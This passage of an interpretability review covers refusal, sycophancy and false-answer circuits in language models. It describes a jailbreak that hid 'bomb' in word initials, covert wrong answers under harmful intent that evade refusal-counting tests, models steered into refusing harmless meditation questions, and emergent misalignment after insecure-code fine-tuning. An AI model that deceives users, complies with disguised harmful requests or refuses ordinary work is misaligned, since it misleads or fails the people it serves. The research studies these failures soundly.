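The first bracket is the difference between u's output in the two runs. Each g is a gradient, the slope of the target as the input to v changes, measured at one of T points on a straight path from the corrupted run to the clean one. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all edges at once, so the method needs only a small, fixed number of passes (*Beyond Patching*, 2026), while patching needs one run per edge.

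An older version of the method used only the gradient at the clean run. This fails when the model is almost certain to refuse, because small changes then barely affect its output and the gradient is close to zero. Suppose u sends 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, and the gradients at five points along the path are 2, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.7, so EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. The older version gives it 4 × 0 = 0 and discards it, even though the edge helped make the model certain to refuse.

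The scores are estimates, so the top-ranked edges still have to pass the patching tests for faithfulness (F) and necessity (N). A newer variant designed to work better with flat gradients did worse than EAP-IG on two narrow tasks in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*.

The highest-scoring edges don't necessarily form a path through the model. An edge that feeds directly into the target tends to score highly, but its score doesn't show where its information came from. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha therefore drop every edge that isn't on a path from the starting point to the output, then add the next edges in the ranking until the connected circuit has the intended size. This circuit can differ a lot from a set of the same number of top-ranked edges.

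The result also depends on the corruption and the target. The first bracket in the formula is zero for any component that sends the same output in both runs, so EAP-IG can find only components whose output the corruption changes. According to *Beyond Patching*, every version of the method also needs a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one. For refusal, matched harmless prompts are hard to write. An experimenter can instead run the same prompt twice and edit the activations in one run, but then the circuit explains the effect of that edit.

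### Circuits before and after a direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu applied EAP-IG to refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They split each behaviour at a layer where they had extracted a direction by subtraction. The reconstruction circuit consists of earlier edges that produce the activation's projection onto the direction, which they call its coordinate. The transmission circuit consists of later edges through which steering along the direction affects the words of the answer.

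The reconstruction and transmission circuits need different clean and corrupted runs. For refusal, the clean run for reconstruction was the intact model reading a harmful prompt, and the corrupted run was the same model with the refusal direction erased at every layer. The target was the coordinate at layer 15, summed over the prompt's tokens. For transmission, the clean run was the steered model and the corrupted run was the unsteered one. The target compared the two models' most likely next tokens at every position in the answer where those tokens differed.

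The table shows the main connected circuits.

| Circuit | Edges | Share of candidate edges | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, reconstruction | 699 | 0.27% | 98.8% | 93.9% |
| Refusal, transmission | 8,000 | 4.12% | 87.1% | 99.7% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (prompt direction) | 16,451 | 6.30% | 101.3% | 87.4% |
| Sycophancy, reconstruction (response direction) | 14,656 | 3.11% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
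| Sycophancy, transmission | 2,998 | 4.27% | 91.6% | 99.7% |

### Refusal

The reconstruction circuit for refusal uses 699 of 260,956 candidate edges. These were enough to rebuild almost the entire coordinate on 64 prompts not used in the search.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then tested whether the coordinate matters for refusal itself, using the 3,000 top-ranked edges instead of the connected 699. Ablating these edges lowered the model's average log-odds of refusing from 4.943 to −9.734, or about 17,000 to 1 against refusing. Ablating random sets of the same size left the average between 4.55 and 4.70.

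Next, they kept the edges ablated but restored one number at each prompt token, the layer-15 coordinate, to its value in the intact run. The log-odds rose to 4.099:

recovered = (4.099 − (−9.734)) / (4.943 − (−9.734)) = 13.833 / 14.677 = 94.2%

Almost all the damage from ablating the edges passed through a single direction. This is much better evidence than steering alone because it connects the direction to the earlier components that supply it. However, the effect was measured only at the end of the prompt, and the paper doesn't claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

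Removing the direction at layer 15 alone lowered the log-odds only to −4.064, so ablating the edges must have done more than set the coordinate to zero. The ablation may have pushed the coordinate below zero, because some of the remaining edges work against refusal. It may also have changed other parts of the state that matter only when the coordinate is low.

The same 3,000 edges passed a test on written answers. The model refused 93.8% of harmful prompts normally and 6.3% with the direction erased. It refused 95.3% when only these edges kept their clean values and 20.3% when only these edges lost them.

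Full steering reduced refusals from 98.4% to 3.1%. Refusals fell to 9.4% when the steering could act only through the 8,000 edges, but stayed at 98.4% when it could act through every edge except those. A random circuit of the same size transmitted none of the steering effect.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also joined two circuits into a route from prompt to output. They combined the 699 edges with 10,000 later ones, found in a separate search that used the erased direction as the corruption. The 10,699 edges reached F = 85.6%, just over the conventional 85%, and N = 99.7%. A direct search from input to output needed 21,605 connected edges to do about as well. In written answers, the model refused 90.6% of harmful prompts with only the two-part circuit intact, compared with 51.6% for a directly found set of the same size that was not required to be connected. The corrupted model refused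 31.3% in this test and 6.3% in the earlier one, so the percentages from the two tests shouldn't be compared directly.

The 699-edge circuit is the closest thing in this literature to a compact refusal circuit, but it explains less than its scores suggest. Both runs contain the same harmful prompt, so a component that recognises the words "nerve agent" and passes this on along another direction could send the same output in both. EAP-IG would then score it zero. The 699 edges therefore show how the model rebuilds the refusal direction after it has been erased. Recognising that a request is harmful may involve many more edges, and finding them would require a corrupted run that uses a matched harmless request.

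### Sycophancy

For sycophancy, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used two directions, one from the end of the prompt at layer 15 and one averaged over the tokens of the response at layer 20. On 300 questions, steering along the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and normal answers, steering along the response direction closed 21.0%, and steering along both closed 74.9%.

A small set of edges again carried nearly all of the steering effect. Steering along the response direction lowered the judge's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and to 39.4 when it could act only through 2,998 edges. Blocking those edges brought the score back to 80.0.

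Reconstruction required a large circuit. The 3,000 top-ranked edges rebuilt both coordinates well, with F at 103.0% and 97.9%, but they included edges right next to the target and didn't form complete paths from the input. When the authors required complete paths, the prompt direction needed 16,451 edges to pass the 85% criterion. The response direction still failed it at 14,656 edges, the largest size tested. Smaller connected circuits had only modest effects on the model's answers in a test of just eight questions.

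The prompt direction is the fairest comparison with refusal because both targets were at layer 15 and both searches had the same candidate edges. Sycophancy needed about 24 times as many edges as refusal. However, the corruption in the refusal runs erased the coordinate, while in the sycophancy runs it replaced the coordinate with its value under the opposite instruction. The authors also warn against comparing edge counts across unmatched targets.

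These circuits explain a change in one coordinate, but a real instruction not to be sycophantic changes much else in the model. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu therefore repeated the search using the instructions themselves as the contrast. The clean run had an instruction to be sycophantic, the corrupted run had the opposite instruction, and the target was the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one. This search produced the sycophancy graph discussed earlier. At 9,776 edges, the circuit was necessary but far from sufficient (N = 101.1%, F = 16.9%), and it reached F = 76.8% only at 99,979 edges. With only the larger circuit intact, the model's answers scored 75.1 for sycophancy, close to the normal 80.5. Ablating that circuit lowered the score to 20.5. The researchers regard it as sufficient for the behaviour, but they had no random circuit of the same size for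 comparison, and a mechanism with so many edges is hardly compact.

Ablating the 50 top-ranked edges lowered the sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating 50 random edges lowered it to 72.0. But the top-ranked edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate. They strongly affect sycophancy, but they don't supply the direction that researchers use to control it.

A final experiment measured how much of the instruction's effect passes through the response direction. The model's preference was defined as the average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer minus that of the normal one. It was 0.251 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.146 under the opposite one, a difference of 0.397. Replacing the layer-20 coordinate along this direction in the first run with its value from the second, at every response token, lowered the preference by 0.118 (29.7%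 of the difference), to 0.133. Replacing everything in the layer-20 state except that coordinate removed 48.5% of the difference, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. The remaining 19.2% probably survived because later layers could still attend to the original instruction in the prompt.

The response direction is therefore one of several ways the instruction affects the answer. For refusal, a single coordinate recovered nearly all of the lost signal, but the corruption had targeted that same coordinate. The equivalent test was not run with harmful and harmless requests, so part of the contrast between the two behaviours may come from differences between the experiments.

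Because the model had been told to be sycophantic, a circuit found this way may also largely be a circuit for following instructions about tone. A model that agrees without such an instruction that Sydney is the capital of Australia might use other edges, such as those leading from the heads that carry a user's opinion. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

### Refusing harmful prompts is not enough

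A refusal circuit should block harmful requests and let harmless ones through. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports circuits with nearly perfect results on harmful prompts, but its evidence doesn't establish that they let harmless ones through.

One paper searched for MLP neurons involved in refusal in Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B by learning a mask that switches each neuron on or off. Training favoured a small set of neurons that would produce refusals to harmful prompts when all other MLP neurons were off, and that would leave the model giving harmful answers when the set itself was switched off. Llama and Qwen were base models, without chat or safety training. For Mistral, the paper's appendix lists the instruction-tuned version.

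On harmful prompts from a different dataset, the results were as follows.

| Refusal rate | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 48.0% | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Selected neurons only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All other neurons only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each circuit contained 0.74–0.80% of the units covered by the mask. Yu and colleagues describe this as under 1% of the model's parameters, but the mask covered only MLP neurons. The attention layers stayed whole, so the working network was much larger than 1% of the model.

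The bigger problem is that the refusal rate jumped from 48% or less to 100%. A faithful circuit would refuse roughly the same prompts as the whole model, but the isolated Mistral circuit refused more than six times as many. All the training prompts were harmful, so the training never rewarded the circuit for answering a harmless question. A network that had lost almost all of its MLP neurons and replied "I can't help with that" to everything would also have scored 100%. Yu and colleagues report no test of the isolated circuits on harmless prompts, so we can't tell from their results whether the circuits determine when the model refuses or only produce the words of a refusal.

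They do report how often models refused harmless prompts in a different experiment, which restricted safety training to the selected neurons. Llama then refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in a test of excessive caution, compared with 18.8% after ordinary training. These figures suggest that the neurons are a good place to make changes, but they measure the complete model after retraining, not the isolated circuit. Training the same number of random neurons also kept the rate low, at 2.8%.

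The ablation results are more informative. On another set of harmful prompts, switching off the selected neurons reduced refusals from 55.3% to 0% in Llama, from 61.0% to 0.6% in Qwen and from 35.8% to 0.6% in Mistral. Switching off random neurons reduced refusals to 37.7% in Llama and 22.6% in Qwen, and raised them to 42.1% in Mistral. The selected neurons are more important for refusal than random ones, but the large drop in Qwen from switching off random neurons shows that general damage to a model can easily be mistaken for a specific effect.

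Yu and colleagues also found different neurons when they repeated the search from scratch on the same model. Two circuits shared, on average, only 26% of the neurons that appeared in either. They conclude that the model implements refusal redundantly. The penalty that keeps the mask small may also reduce the overlap, because it can keep one neuron from a group of similar ones and drop the rest, as it did for hallucination neurons.

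The same objection applies less strongly to the circuits of Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu. Their tests of refusal circuits also used harmful prompts, but the edges in their circuits keep their values from the intact run. On a harmless request, the refusal coordinate should be low in that run, so a circuit that reproduces it should not cause a refusal.

### Where refusal is computed

Researchers can't yet identify every connection involved in refusal, and they only partly agree on which kinds of component produce it. Several studies find that MLP layers contribute much of the refusal behavior, but they differ on which layers matter and on which components distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

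Cheng and colleagues studied how refusal steering spreads through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared steered and unsteered answers token by token, an approach that Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu later adopted. In tests on both harmful and harmless prompts, 8% to 11% of the edges after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect. The edges outside this circuit recovered almost none of it.

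In the two smaller models, they also trained steering vectors by two other methods. The three vectors for each model pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the larger of any two circuits generally contained at least about 90% of the smaller one's edges, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Different directions at one layer can evidently feed the same later circuit, which bears on the claim by Wollschläger and colleagues that several refusal directions mean several mechanisms.

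To find out which components the steering acts on, Cheng and colleagues blocked one route at a time. An attention head determines which tokens to attend to and what information to copy from them. Freezing the attention pattern at its unsteered values reduced the success of steering by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the copied information reduced it by 64%. Steering therefore changes what heads copy much more than which tokens they attend to. Preventing the steering vector from acting directly on MLP layers reduced success by 45%. About half of the strongest edges led into MLP layers, which the researchers say they did not examine closely.

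Some of the heads had interpretable effects. When the researchers translated the vector's effect through one head in Gemma into words, the top results included "prohibition" and "forbidding", even for a steering vector that was itself uninterpretable. However, these results all describe what happens after someone adds a vector. They don't cover the layers before the steering point, where the unmodified model would have to recognise that a request is harmful.

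Weng, He and colleagues (*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, 2026) studied the unmodified computation in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They separated recognising harm from "writing" refusal. They measured recognition by training probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the output of a single attention or MLP layer. They measured writing by converting the residual stream into word scores before and after each layer, and recording how far the layer shifted those scores from words that begin compliance towards words that begin a refusal.

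Harmfulness was easier to detect from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, however, MLP layers did more than attention to favour refusal words on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. Chat training strengthened this MLP effect in every pair of base and chat models, but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to detect. The median share of the effect that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. In models that reason before they answer, harmfulness remained detectable throughout the reasoning, but the effect on refusal words was strong only just before the first word of the answer.

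In a causal test, Weng and colleagues inserted attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the run on a matched harmless prompt. In Gemma4-12B, this raised refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100. When they also reset a few later MLP layers to their original outputs, refusals fell back to 16. Refusals in Qwen3-8B similarly rose from 11 to 39, then fell to 14 with the reset. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusals stayed at 29 after the attention outputs were inserted.

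A comparison on new prompts supports the role of MLP layers. In three models, resetting the later MLP layers removed 27% to 83% of the shift towards refusal. Resetting attention at the same layers removed at most 19%, and made the shift larger in two models. The choice of later MLP layers seems to matter less. In Gemma, a random set of them blocked 74% of the shift on harmless prompts, compared with 82% for the selected set, so the signal probably passes through many of them. The attention layers in this comparison were in the middle of the network (layers 10 to 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example), while the probes showed the clearest advantage for attention in early layers, so the experiment supports a route from attention to MLP layers more firmly than the early location.

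These results can be consistent with a refusal coordinate at layer 15. The middle layers might determine whether the model refuses and store the result along a direction, and late MLP layers might then mainly turn that result into words such as "I can't". Weng and colleagues' writing score would miss the first step if the middle layers represent refusal in a form that doesn't yet resemble output words.

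*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) gives attention a larger part in that decision. It measured whether each component's output pointed towards the refusal direction. MLP outputs generally did so on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads did so on harmful prompts and stopped or reversed on harmless ones. The paper suggests that MLP layers supply a constant push towards refusal and that attention adjusts it to the request. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that MLP layers respond selectively to harm, because the two studies measured different things. The measure of direction ignores size, and an output can point the same way on both kinds of prompt while being much larger on one.

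Studies also disagree about which layers matter. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) applied EAP-IG to refusal and also found that MLP outputs received the most attribution in every model and category it analysed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the highest-scoring components were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with few in between. The final layer fits the account that refusal is written late, but the early layers don't. They may score highly because EAP-IG also counts a component's effects through later components. An early MLP layer that helps represent the meaning of the request would then score highly for refusal, even though it doesn't directly make the word "can't" more likely.

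## Circuits built from interpretable features

The refusal and sycophancy circuits connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, each of which does many unrelated things. Researchers can instead divide the model into features, which are smaller units that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "bleach" or "request for a weapon". A circuit made of features should be easier to understand because it shows which concepts led to a refusal or a false answer.

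### How an attribution graph works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few active features. Each feature adds its own vector to the result, so an experimenter can remove a feature by setting its value to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its experiments in Gemma-2-2B using SAEs with 425,984 features in total. Only 10,700 to 31,100 of them had different values on the clean and corrupted versions of an example, and the rest automatically scored zero.

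An SAE describes an activation, but not how an MLP layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder learns to reproduce that step with a few active features, so it can replace the layer's neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.

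They then draw an attribution graph for one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Attention patterns stay frozen at their values from the original run. This makes the input to each feature a simple sum, and the edge from feature s to a later feature t has the weight

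A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation changes the input to t. Suppose a "weapon" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "harmful request" feature, and a "how do I make" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1 to the same feature. If an error node contributes 1, the total input is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 1) + 1 = 5. The graph does not explain the error node's contribution, which is a fifth of the total.

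Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph and then group related features by hand. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but loses 20% of the explained behaviour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

Two scores measure how much the error nodes leave unexplained. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence. It was 0.80 for one representative graph from an 18-layer test model. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt without passing through an error node, and it was 0.61 for the same graph. Error nodes leave much more unexplained in some other graphs. When a user asked for malicious code in a request with scrambled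 spelling, Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features got their input.

Freezing attention also means the graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted one but leaves out the match between the two "Aunts", the essential step in an induction head. The method therefore misses most of the best-known circuit in language models. It could miss just as much of sycophancy, where a few attention heads carry the user's opinion.

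The graph reproduces the model's output by construction because the error nodes correct for every difference, so the match is not evidence that the graph describes the real mechanism. To test that, researchers have to change features in the original model and see whether the predicted effects follow. In such tests, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse for effects many layers later.

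### False answers about familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of its case studies describes a partial circuit for a common kind of misinformation, in which a model invents a fact about a person.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph, this apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Their input came partly from features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this tendency. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball".

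Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Claude name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it respond with words suggesting uncertainty.

The researchers then looked at an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though less so than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the known-answer features were inactive, and Claude said it could not confidently name a paper. The false answer about Karpathy seems to arise because his familiar name switches off the default response, even though the model lacks the specific fact.

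Unlike the H-Neurons, which predict false answers without explaining them, these features have distinct roles in a sequence of steps. But Lindsey and colleagues infer that they found only part of the mechanism, because activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The graph also shows only active features, so the researchers had to compare the Batkin and Jordan prompts to learn which suppressed features to add. The account concerns whether Claude attempts an answer, so it explains little about a model that repeats a user's mistake.

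### Refusal, a jailbreak and a user's hint

To study refusal, Lindsey and colleagues computed graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential and strongly connected to one another. Some respond to particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, and are active mostly in ordinary text. They feed into general "harmful request" features, which are active mostly when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. These general features activate refusal features in later layers.

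Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general feature and to refusal. This account would include the step of recognising harm, which the 699-edge refusal circuit may leave out. The features also formed several loose groups, which fits the finding that refusal involves more than one direction.

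This sequence can fail when the prompt is a jailbreak, meaning it is designed to get around a model's refusals. One jailbreak hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked how to make one. Claude spelled out the word, began to comply, and refused at the start of the next sentence. According to the graph, Claude produced the letters through separate routes, and no feature represented the whole word until Claude had written it. Even after that, features for bombs only weakly activated the "harmful request" features.

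Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model had not yet combined the topic with the request to make something. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word, Claude could refuse at once. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to only 6%. Here, harmful compliance began because the model failed to represent the request as harmful, which is the first of the two routes Zhao and colleagues distinguished.

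The graph explains the late refusal less well. It links the refusal to "new sentence" features. Suppressing these features kept Claude complying when attention patterns could change, but not when they were frozen. The refusal therefore depends on how the model computes its attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

The paper's closest case to sycophancy has the same gap. The user poses a calculation that multiplies the cosine of 23423 by 5, and says that they got 4 by hand. Claude can't work out the cosine, and instead works backwards from 4 to report a value of 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's working changed to match. The graph shows how Claude made up the cosine, but not why it attended to the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy features might be involved.

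### False answers under "harm pressure"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from November, describes a later study that examined attention directly. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions, each with two options. When each question followed a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, and a model that reliably chose the wrong option to mislead the user would score close to zero.

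The harmful context rarely changed which option the model represented as correct: a "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of the questions. Normally, certain attention heads use this feature to locate the right option and move its letter to the token where the model answers. How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on the features at both. In the harmful context, a "refuse-and-redirect" feature at the answer token interacts with harm-detection features at the options, which lowers attention to whichever option looks harmful.

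For example, the right option might get an attention score of 3 for being correct and lose 2.5 because it looks harmful, leaving 0.5. If the wrong option scores 1, the head attends to it more and copies the wrong letter. In practice, the two options often had similar scores, which would explain why accuracy ended up near chance.

Anthropic's researchers tested this account by steering single features.

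| Condition | Accuracy | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 100% | |
| Harmful intent | 48.1% | 0% |
| Harmful intent, "refuse-and-redirect" suppressed | 93% | 87% |
| Harmful intent, harm detection raised on the wrong option | 81% | 63% |

The last column divides the gain by the 51.9 points lost. Suppressing "refuse-and-redirect" only where it affects some middle-layer heads worked just as well as suppressing it generally, which supports the claim that it acts through attention.

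Lowering harm detection on the right option did not consistently restore accuracy, even though it should have. Anthropic suggests that several features across many layers may detect harm, so suppressing one would not be enough. Parts of the activations that the features didn't capture also interacted with "refuse-and-redirect".

The researchers chose the feature using the same 129 questions they tested it on, and they report no comparison with steering random features. Still, this is one of the few feature studies that explain a behaviour across a set of prompts instead of a single prompt. It also connects two of the three behaviours, because a feature associated with refusal makes the model give false answers. A safety test that only counted refusals would miss this, since the model appears to comply. The base model scored 100% even with harmful intent added, so the effect appears only after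 further training, though the mechanism may have existed earlier.

### Features that become active when others are removed

If a model has several routes to refusal, a graph of its active features may omit the backup routes. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for refusal features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each harmful prompt, they collected the SAE features closest to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the start of the answer. Ablating the remaining features made Llama comply with most of the prompts and Gemma with a minority of them. Across all prompts, they selected 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma.

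Many of these features (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on prompts where they were supposed to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the ablation, it failed on many prompts where it had previously worked, even though removing a feature that is already at zero should change nothing. The researchers conclude that the inactive features switch on after the active ones are removed and compensate for their loss.

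For Llama, the evidence for a backup is weaker than this suggests. 74% of the dormant features became active on standard tokens that surround the user's message, and about 97% of those did so on the first token of the input. The model processes text from left to right, so the request can't affect activations at the first token, and features that activate there can't be a second check on whether the request is harmful. They may just reflect how the ablation disturbs the model.

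In Gemma, the dormant features became active on a wider range of tokens. When the researchers activated them artificially, Gemma called meditation harmful, and at higher strengths it refused to answer questions about meditation. Llama instead produced garbled text containing the word "no". The evidence that refusal features are redundant is therefore stronger for Gemma than for Llama.

As a control, Prakash and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen active features. This caused compliance on no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma, which rules out general damage as the main explanation. However, the selected features all pointed roughly along the refusal direction, so removing them together would also remove part of that direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that each feature has its own role.

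The meaning of the features is uncertain too. Most had descriptions related to punctuation or programming. The researchers assigned Llama's features to categories of harm based on the prompts that activated them, and asked three people to do the same based on the descriptions and example texts. The two sets of labels agreed only 13.4% of the time. Prakash and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features, so another SAE might produce a noticeably different list of refusal features from the same model.

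### From one prompt to a behaviour

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as proof that certain mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but can't guarantee it.

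Researchers could draw graphs for many prompts and look for shared features, but overlap is hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word occurs. Larger transcoders had even more specific features. Two refusal graphs might therefore share few features and still describe the same mechanism. Researchers can reveal the resemblance by grouping similar features by hand, but this also lets them see a resemblance that isn't there.

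Lindsey and colleagues provide good evidence from 200 prompts that refusal features recur. But they don't report ablating the recurring features as a group, on either new kinds of harmful prompts or harmless ones, so the features' faithfulness and necessity are unknown. The known-entity account has even less support across prompts because it is based on a handful of names.

Overlap between behaviours raises the same problem. A small informal experiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs, to compare refusal with sycophancy. For refusal, it contrasted harmful and harmless prompts. For sycophancy, it contrasted multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence claiming that three other AIs agreed on a wrong answer. At each layer, it kept features that were close to the behaviour's direction and had a measurable effect on the output. The two lists shared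 no features at any reported layer. The strongest refusal feature was in layer 11 and the strongest for sycophancy was in layer 18.

This is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, but the two sets of prompts differed in topic and format, which alone could produce different features. The experiment compared features only within the same layer, so a refusal feature in an early layer could still influence a sycophancy feature in a later one. The SAEs were trained on the base model, not the chat version, and the main sycophancy feature also responded to logical and mathematical notation. Pressure from other AIs may also work differently from pressure from a user.

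Some studies apply feature methods to these behaviours in other models. *CRaFT* (2026) uses cross-layer transcoders to select refusal features by their place in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares graphs for ordinary prompts and attacks, including one pair in which a failed attack reduced the graph from 90 nodes to 33. For sycophancy, *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects the 50 features in each of three models whose descriptions best match the word "sycophantic". This is a convenient way to find candidates, but the descriptions can be wrong, and the selection doesn't show how the features are connected.

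In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped SAE features into 270 clusters according to the tasks that activate them. Steering these clusters raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 38.3% to 98.6%. The set contains no harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show whether steering also makes the model refuse those.

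Their results on false answers are more informative about whether one circuit could be responsible. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, a cluster labelled "Country Identification" was more active when Gemma 2 2B answered falsely. On NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions, the same cluster was more active when the model answered correctly. Sun and colleagues conclude that errors on TruthfulQA come from recalling associations without enough checking, and errors on NQ-Open from poor coordination between different kinds of recall. Question topics might explain part of the reversal, for example if the model knows more about countries than about the other subjects in NQ-Open. But if the reversal is real, suppressing this cluster should reduce false answers on TruthfulQA and increase them on NQ-Open.

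## Experiments that retrain the model

Intervening on a running model shows what a component does under the current weights. Retraining changes the weights, so it can show whether training on one behaviour also changes others, and whether an added constraint can prevent this. Behaviours that always change together probably share part of their mechanism. This evidence is indirect, because training may change many mechanisms at once. A behaviour can also change while the components linked to it barely change, as with the sycophancy heads that persisted after alignment training.

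### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues took finished language models and continued training them (fine-tuning) on a small dataset of 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The misbehaviour largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. Emergent misalignment therefore seemed to depend on the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

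A judge model usually scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it is coherent and scores low for alignment.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues later produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, which is closer to misinformation. In one medical example, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the assistant claims that starting an exercise routine disqualifies a person from donating blood. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some examples cause more misalignment than others, and that the examples that cause the most differ from model to model.

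In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families tested. GPT-4.1's average fell from 93.3 to 41.9 out of 100, but was 93.6 after training on secure code. The effect is less consistent in smaller open models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the same code with the educational framing. If anything, this reverses the difference that defined emergent misalignment, in which insecure code produced more misaligned answers than the educational version.

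These rates don't measure refusal or sycophancy directly, because the standard questions are open-ended, such as how to make a quick buck. A high rate shows that training on one kind of bad answer leads the model to give other kinds, but it doesn't show that training changes how the model responds to harmful requests or mistaken users.

### A shared direction and a persona

One explanation is that different kinds of bad data move a model in the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) used subtraction to compute misalignment directions in models trained on different datasets. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) note in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that intervening on the shared direction also suppressed misalignment across models.

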